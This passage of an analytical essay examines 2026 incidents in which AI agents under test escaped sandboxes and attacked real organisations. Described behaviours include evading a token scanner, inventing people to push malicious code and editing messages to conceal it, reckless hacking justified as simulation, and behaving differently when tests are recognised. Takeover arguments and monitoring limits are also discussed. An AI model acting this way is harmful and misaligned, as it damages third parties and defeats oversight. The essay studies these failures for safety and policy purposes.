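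OpenAI also did not use its automated monitors on these tests, though it ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The monitors read the reasoning that agents write down as they work. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is for the improved system it had in August, so the July version might have been slower.

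On the care test, more care would therefore probably have helped. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough on its own, since the repairs in early July did not prevent the next escape. But also finding out what the agents were doing and monitoring later runs would probably have prevented the break-in or made it much smaller.

There is little evidence that competition contributed to the incidents. The model that did most of the damage was not meant for release, so its test was not tied to a launch date. The test could still have been part of a hurried research programme. OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the June run continue or why the monitors did not cover these tests. Saving computing power is one possible reason, but a company without rivals would also want to save it.

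The outside investigation could not settle this question. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the text.

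One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The report is still good evidence about the agents, because the investigators could check over a thousand full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the company had not asked them to investigate why its managers and staff acted as they did.

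### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six runs were in exercises from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

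- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
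- In another run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

By the time it published these findings, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims. Neither had noticed the attack.

The first search had also missed an incident. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, during another of the contractor's exercises. Anthropic says it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious.

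Irregular was also involved in incidents at other developers. Meta blamed the contractor for accidentally giving one of Meta's models internet access, and said the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Huo called Meta's statement brief and vague (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026). Two days after Meta's disclosure, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

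The programmer Simon Willison's running record of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), includes one more at OpenAI and three at Google, all in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI's model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, as Claude Opus 4.7 had done, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have used the same exercise. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and, according to Google, stopped each time it identified the company as real.

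Because the nine incidents at four developers all involved a single contractor, they are not nine independent pieces of evidence that developers are careless. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models.

But hiring a contractor does not remove a developer's duty of care, and checking whether a sealed computer can reach the internet is easy. If such checks cost a developer $100,000 a year and each break-in cost its victims $1 million, preventing one break-in every ten years would justify the checks. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have tested the connections before the exercises began and watched the runs as they happened. By the care test, Anthropic was careless, and the other three developers probably were too, though they have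 said less about what they checked.

### Anthropic's account of the causes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, found that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, and that nothing else stopped the model when the set-up was wrong. The company had also needed clear limits in the instructions, a procedure for checking that the sandbox was sealed, and a monitor that could step in during a run.

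This weakness is surprising because Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring and paused most new product features. In that effort, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In July, it had observed that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The gap therefore looks more like a misjudgement of where the danger was than a deliberate sacrifice of safety to save time.

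Anthropic's training had problems too. A faulty reinforcement learning task can reward cheating, for instance when it has no honest solution and only a model that cheats can earn the reward. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its main collection of tasks for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

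Under the new process, automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and models kept training on those tasks. More monitoring would not have solved this problem, because the monitors had already flagged the tasks.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real faulty tasks to see what effect they could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far in the hacking simulations.

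The experiment shows that faulty tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents. In August, Anthropic suspected that faulty tasks were part of the cause. In September, it reported that it had found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, one of the main problems, and that this reasoning had not become more common as training went on.

Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

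In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning parts of Mythos 5's attack with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

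In July, Anthropic had also found it encouraging that its newest model had stopped by itself, but when researchers reran that attack, the model usually continued. The September analysis is less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, and more convincing because it is based on experiments and not just on what the models wrote about themselves.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both kinds of misalignment in earlier reports on its models, but its tests before release had not shown that they could be this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

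It also has no reliable fix. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The knowledge test gives different answers for the break-ins and the models' misconduct, as it did for the Castle Bravo explosion and the fallout. The answer for the break-ins is no, because Anthropic could have prevented them with a properly sealed sandbox. For the misconduct it is partly yes, because even a careful developer without rivals might have trained a model with these faults and failed to detect how serious they were.

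Competition is a plausible reason why training tasks were produced faster than anyone could check them, since a company without rivals could more easily have waited. Anthropic does not give this reason, though. Its month-long freeze and its decision in February to discard three days of training after signs of cheating show that it could slow down once it noticed a problem. The Next Web reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic saying that the industry put competition ahead of safety. His statement is evidence of the general atmosphere, but it does not explain why nobody checked the contractor's connection.

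### A government institute makes a similar mistake

AISI has no customers or commercial product to launch. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

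In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although in several cases only alert individuals had prevented it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alarm on 28 July.

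AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so that they could download tools and so that the test would show what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The misconfigured tests failed because people were wrong about what the models could reach, whereas AISI's staff knew what the models could reach but misjudged what they would do with that access.

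AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Some of the exercises also contained mistakes that led agents to believe there was no solution within the rules. These mistakes do not fully explain the attacks, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

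AISI could have taken better precautions. It writes that it already uses finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, and it has since begun adding them to its simulated networks. It also had no monitor designed to watch this test as it ran. The danger was already public when the misconduct in AISI's test began on 25 July. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and on 23 July Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests.

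In its defence, AISI points out that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such evaluations. The owner of the tugs without radios could also have cited common practice in his industry. AISI's approach was easier to excuse when models were less capable, but by late July it no longer matched the known risk.

AISI therefore omitted a worthwhile precaution (the care test), but not because of competition, at least directly (the rivalry test). Of these incidents, its case is the best evidence that an organisation of experts can make such an omission without pressure from competitors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had suspected that the developers' incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. AISI's case makes that less likely, because AISI had no model to sell.

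Competition may still have contributed indirectly. AISI's judgement became outdated because models improved quickly, partly because developers were competing. Anthropic, which made Mythos 5, also had rivals, and if it had spent another year correcting the model's recklessness, AISI's open connection might have done no harm. AISI is also a testing institute, not a developer, so its mistake can't show how a developer would behave without competitors.

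### The verdicts on the incidents

The table applies the tests to the break-ins and attempted break-ins. Where the models' own misalignment changes an answer, the table mentions it separately.

| Case | How models reached the internet | Care test | Rivalry test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | They broke out through unknown software flaws | Probably yes | Doubtful | Probably no, because staff had seen warnings |
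| Anthropic: four incidents | A mistake left access open | Yes | Doubtful | No; partly yes for the misalignment |
| OpenAI: contractor's test | A mistake left access open | Probably yes | Doubtful | No |
| Meta | A mistake left access open | Probably yes | Doubtful | Probably no |
| Google: three incidents | A contractor's test reached real systems | Probably yes | Doubtful | Probably no |
| AISI | AISI allowed it on purpose | Yes | No, except indirectly | No; partly yes for the misalignment |

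"Doubtful" means that nobody has published evidence about what these companies would have done without rivals, so competition may still have been important. The evidence that the companies omitted precautions is much stronger, because they have listed those precautions themselves and have since adopted many of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had monitors, security teams and published policies, and OpenAI later halted some of its most advanced training, so neither company was generally reckless. But both protected their products better than their tests. A developer can be careful in one part of its work and careless in another, so an overall safety grade may be a poor guide to whether it has taken a particular precaution.

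### What the disclosures leave out

The developers chose what to disclose. According to Willison, Google knew about its three cases in July but did not make them public until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune after The Information, a technology news site, reported it.

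Outsiders found other cases. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. They also reported that agents working on a web research exercise had spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. These cases suggest that the first disclosures covered only part of what had happened.

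A developer that does not search its records for incidents will have none to report. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have ten incidents. Alder searches its records and discloses nine, while Birch never searches. Alder looks much more dangerous, although the only difference is that Alder was more careful afterwards. The four developers with confirmed cases are also the four with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The lack of reports from the other five is therefore poor evidence that their tests were safer.

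A legal duty to report incidents would only partly solve this problem. The Next Web points out that such duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that detecting one can be very expensive. Few developers could search 481 million transcripts, and even Anthropic took until August to find an attack from January.

The testers had also deliberately weakened safeguards, so the incidents can't show how often the public versions of these models would do the same. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

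But developers do run their most capable models without these protections, before anyone knows what the models can do. The tests are therefore close to the real conditions for a danger that begins inside a laboratory. Some of the missing protections would also have failed. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, but it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A separate monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

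The sample probably understates the role of ignorance, for much the same reason as the sample of older disasters. Investigators can only count attacks that leave a recognisable trace, and they learn what to look for from earlier attacks. The sample may also understate the role of competition, because the companies did most of the investigating themselves and had little reason to ask whether their own schedules had contributed.

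Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents. The agreement lasts at least eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigators can therefore ask staff why nobody checked the connection and whether they were in a hurry.

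## What tests of AI models can and cannot show

A developer that has no rivals and takes every known precaution can still release a dangerous model, because its tests may miss the danger. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### Rare failures

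Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that a developer sees no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

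p ≈ 3/n.

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 test runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but can't say that it is zero. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 1 in 8 per launch. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone.

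A failure rate can be much lower than 3 in 1,000 and still matter. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests in July 2026, it found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs is only about 4 per cent:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 0.04.

A developer would need about 70,000 runs, which is 3 divided by the failure rate, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. If each test lasted 20 hours and the developer ran 1,000 at a time, all 70,000 would take about two months, or six days with ten times the computing power.

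Even 70,000 runs are few compared with how often people use a popular model. If n test runs produce no failures and customers then use the model N times, up to 3N/n of those uses could fail, by the rule of three. After 70,000 clean tests, for example, 10 million uses could include up to about 430 failures.

That might be tolerable if each failure only deleted a file. But suppose each failure would be a catastrophe, and the developer wants to show that the expected number over the model's lifetime is below 0.01. Then 3N/n must be below 0.01, so n must be more than 300 times N. Even a developer without rivals could not run the model in tests 300 times as often as everyone else will ever run it.

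### Why the failures cluster

The calculation of 70,000 runs assumes that the runs are independent, and Anthropic's were not. All six failures came from one contractor's exercises, where internet access was open by mistake, and four of the six came from repeats of one exercise. Whether Claude attacked a real system therefore depended heavily on the exercise, and thousands of repeats of a properly sealed exercise would have revealed no such failures.

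Suppose a contractor offers 1,000 exercises, and three contain a fault that leads the model to attack a real system. A developer picks 70 exercises at random and runs each one 1,000 times. Even with 70,000 runs, the chance that it has picked any of the faulty exercises is only about 20 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to pick about 630 exercises. If repeats of the same exercise always give the same result, the n in the rule of three is the number of exercises, and 70 clean exercises show only that fewer than about 4 per cent are faulty.

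Clustering also makes the failure rate hard to state. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven runs with such attacks, or 1 in 69 million. But when it simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this figure is probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the automated auditor that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two rates come from different mixes of situations, and nobody knows which mix a model will meet in use.

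The simulation suggests that developers could find rare failures with fewer tests by looking for the conditions that cause them. At a failure rate of 82 per cent, two runs give a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. But Anthropic designed the simulation after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. A developer that does not know the right conditions may run 70,000 tests and still miss the fault.

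### Failures that take hours to appear

A short test can't reveal a failure that takes a long time to develop. In July 2026 OpenAI described the misconduct that had made it pause staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub, which a half-hour test would have ended too soon to catch.

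In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it used an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI concluded that its monitors had to consider the whole sequence of actions.

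OpenAI turned these failures into new tests. It had also found that its models tended to lose their instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, new safeguards stopped considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was minor. But a replay can only cover failures that somebody has already noticed.

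### Results that fit both answers

Biology tests can leave a developer unable to say whether a model is dangerous or safe. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory skills.

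A written biology test can add very little information about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one in five models at a certain level could help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that 95 per cent of these dangerous models would pass the test, and so would 80 per cent of the harmless ones. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to only 23 per cent.

A laboratory trial, in which people attempt real procedures with a model's help, should separate the two groups better. But the results of the trial Anthropic supported were still ambiguous, and they came too late for its newest models.

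A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still treat it as if it is. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic found that it could afford its own such safeguards, but warns that those for more capable models may cost much more.

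Ambiguous results are less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold would move governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. Bengio and his co-authors describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

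### Models that outgrow their tests

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Early in 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would take instead of measuring it.

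METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The time horizon of the leading models had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the gap between 5.3 and 66 hours equals about 15 months of progress.

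METR's estimates of the pace of progress are more reliable than its estimates of how capable a particular model is. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whichever method he used. But a systematic error in the times recorded for people to complete the tasks, as large as the normal variation between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Safety frameworks usually need the less reliable capability estimates, because their rules apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

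Tasks without a checkable answer are harder still to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are still weak at some of the judgement that AI research requires. They also mean that developers can't yet rely on models to invent better safety tests.

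### Models that recognise a test

Running more tests or harder ones won't help much if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of real uses, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will fail in only 0.1 per cent of its tests. A developer that runs a million tests will measure that 0.1 per cent very precisely, but the failure rate in real use will still be ten times as high.

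Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulations, every model that did severe harm had first concluded that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Another AI model had in fact written the people's messages, which may have given them away. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how often the same models would harm real people.

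Questioning the model does not settle the matter. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its attack on real systems, it admitted possible harm more readily when they said no outside observer would see its answers. Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

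### The argument that no developer can be careful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, go much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody can now safely build superhuman AI, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. The argument has four steps:

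1. Developers grow models by training them instead of designing them part by part, and can't read a model's aims from its weights.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. A superhuman AI would therefore probably have aims that its developers did not intend.
3. Such an AI would have reasons to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering. Because it would be much more capable than they are, it would win.
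4. Developers can only study and correct AIs that are too weak to win. Their methods must then work at the first attempt on an AI that is strong enough, because nobody would survive a failure to make a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground for years, but they may have no way to repair it once it is in space.

If this argument is right, the danger seems to come from ignorance, because no available test or safeguard would make the system safe. But a developer could still take one effective precaution by not building it. A developer that accepted the argument and went ahead would be careless under the Hand rule, since the expected loss would be greater than any benefit it would have given up by not building the system. If it went ahead only because it expected a rival to do so, competition would also be a cause.

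In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. They argue that each stage between an initial failure and extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that people would be unable to stop it, survive it or rebuild. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI capable enough to defeat all such efforts, which nobody can check with today's models.

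People who accept that training can produce unintended aims may still reject the last step, because they expect AIs that can do limited damage to arrive before AIs that can do unlimited damage. Developers would then have a chance to learn from failures that people survive.

### Learning from smaller failures

OpenAI argues that developers should release models gradually because no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do. A developer first gives a few people access, watches closely and stops if something goes wrong. It then improves its tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

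Learning from small failures works best if a fault causes many of them for every large one. Suppose a fault causes small failures 100 times as often as catastrophes, and each small failure has a 5 per cent chance of leading the developer to repair it. Repairs then occur at five times the rate of catastrophes, so the chance that a repair comes first is 5 in 6. If small failures are only twice as common as catastrophes, the chance falls to 1 in 11. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an AI that wanted to take control would avoid small failures that might give it away, so people would get the fewest warnings about the AIs they most needed to be warned about.

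AI models have had many small failures so far. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

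Anthropic had also published early examples of the faults behind the more serious incidents. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched a computer for users' credentials. These examples showed what kind of problem to expect but not how bad it could get.

Developers also seem to learn from these failures. In Anthropic's simulations of coding work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The last result is encouraging, but if it came from 150 runs, the true rate could still be up to 2 per cent by the rule of three. When Anthropic replayed moments from the real attacks, Opus 5 usually behaved better than the original models, but in replays of one attack it backed off less often than the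 model that had carried it out.

Lessons from one part of a company may not reach another in time. OpenAI published its case for gradual release on 20 July, a week after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built better monitoring for the model its staff were using, but its automated monitors did not cover the hacking test.

Gradual release also can't undo every failure. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set new records. The method was harmless, but if the model had published instructions for making a dangerous virus, withdrawing them would also have come too late.

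Some failures may also happen before a developer releases anything. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. A developer can also apply the gradual approach inside the company, by limiting what a new model can access and how many staff can use it, but it has to set those limits before it knows what the model can do.

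The incidents give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's second step, since training had produced behaviour that the developers did not want and did not fully understand. They give little support to the third, because Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that only a more capable AI would conceal such things, but that makes this part of their argument hard to test in advance. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that developers can't yet show that a much more capable model would be safe, and that they have learned a good deal from failures that were not catastrophic.

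### How much more time would help

The rivalry test depends here on whether extra time would have exposed the fault. The table gives rough judgements about what waiting could achieve.

| Limit of testing | What more time would allow | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | More test runs, although more computing power can replace much of the time | Failures too rare for any affordable number of runs |
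| Failures in long tasks | Tests that last as long as the real tasks | Situations that no tester thought of |
| Ambiguous biology tests | Laboratory trials that finish before the next model arrives | Doubt about whether the people in a trial resemble a real attacker |
| Abilities that are hard to measure | More long tasks, with measured human times | Disagreement about work that has no checkable answer |
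| Models that recognise tests | Research on more realistic tests | Possibly most of the problem |

Competition's role is clearest in the biology tests. A laboratory trial takes months because people have to run the experiments, and extra computing power can't speed them up much. A developer without rivals could hold back its next model until the trial ended. The results might still be ambiguous, but they would apply to the latest model.

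Slower progress would also help people who build tests of ability. If models' time horizons double every four months, they will be about 2.8 times as long by the time a test that takes six months to build is ready. If they doubled once a year, they would be only about 1.4 times as long. Not all of this pace comes from competition, because a single developer would also want better models.

It is much less clear that more time would solve the problem of models recognising tests. Anthropic calls building tests that represent how a model will behave in real use "an open research problem", and gives this as one reason to slow frontier development. Researchers might solve it in a year, or they might find that each more capable model recognises the new tests too. If no amount of waiting would produce a reliable test, the danger comes from not knowing how models will behave, and removing competition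 would not prevent it.

Waiting does not produce better tests by itself, either. Somebody has to pay for the research, and a company without rivals might prefer to save the money. Some faults also appear only when people use a model, so a developer that doesn't release it will not find them. The extra time would be most useful between the stages of a gradual release, when the developer has new failures to study.

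Yudkowsky and Soares think a few extra months would make almost no difference, because researchers are nowhere near understanding how to give a superhuman AI the right aims. Competition would still matter to them, but mainly because it makes stopping harder for every developer.

Competition can also lead companies to withhold existing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. A company without rivals would not have had this reason to remove it. Even with the full evidence, outsiders might not agree on an answer, because much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and researchers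 at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it meant.

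## What each explanation recommends, and how such measures have worked

A government that blames careless developers will want to punish or inspect them. One that blames competition will look for a way to slow every developer at once, and one that blames ignorance will prepare for failures it can't describe in advance. Other industries have tried most of these measures, and some now apply to AI.

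### Making careless developers pay

Liability is attractive because lawmakers don't need to know which precautions a developer should take. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find them itself. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to be careful when the possible harm is greater than its assets, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

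Suppose Alder is worth $20 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $500 million would halve that chance. This would lower the expected loss by $1 billion, so under the Hand rule Alder would be careless to omit it. But Alder can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution would lower its own expected payment by only $10 million.

Something similar happened in Japan, where the law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) liable without limit for accidents at its Fukushima nuclear plant. In 2008 the company received an estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but it did not build a higher sea wall. After the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO could not pay for all the damage, and the state took control of the company.

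Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. American reactor owners must each buy about $500 million of cover, and after a larger accident they would all contribute to a common fund of roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a stake in the others' safety, which AI developers do not have now. But the Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion, and no insurer could cover an AI disaster that cost trillions.

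The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. This would work only if small accidents came before large ones. It would also give companies another reason not to investigate their own failures. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits already discourage such investigations.

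### Who hires the auditor

An auditor can find a missing precaution before anyone is hurt, but may be reluctant to report it when the company being audited pays for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

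The American plan for AI resembles the old system in Gujarat. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that these controls work, to hire an external auditor, and to give oversight to an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December:

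- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no deadline for finishing an audit, and Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord could lead to legislation. Basu (2026) was less hopeful in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

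In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier company let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it permanently, with much the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

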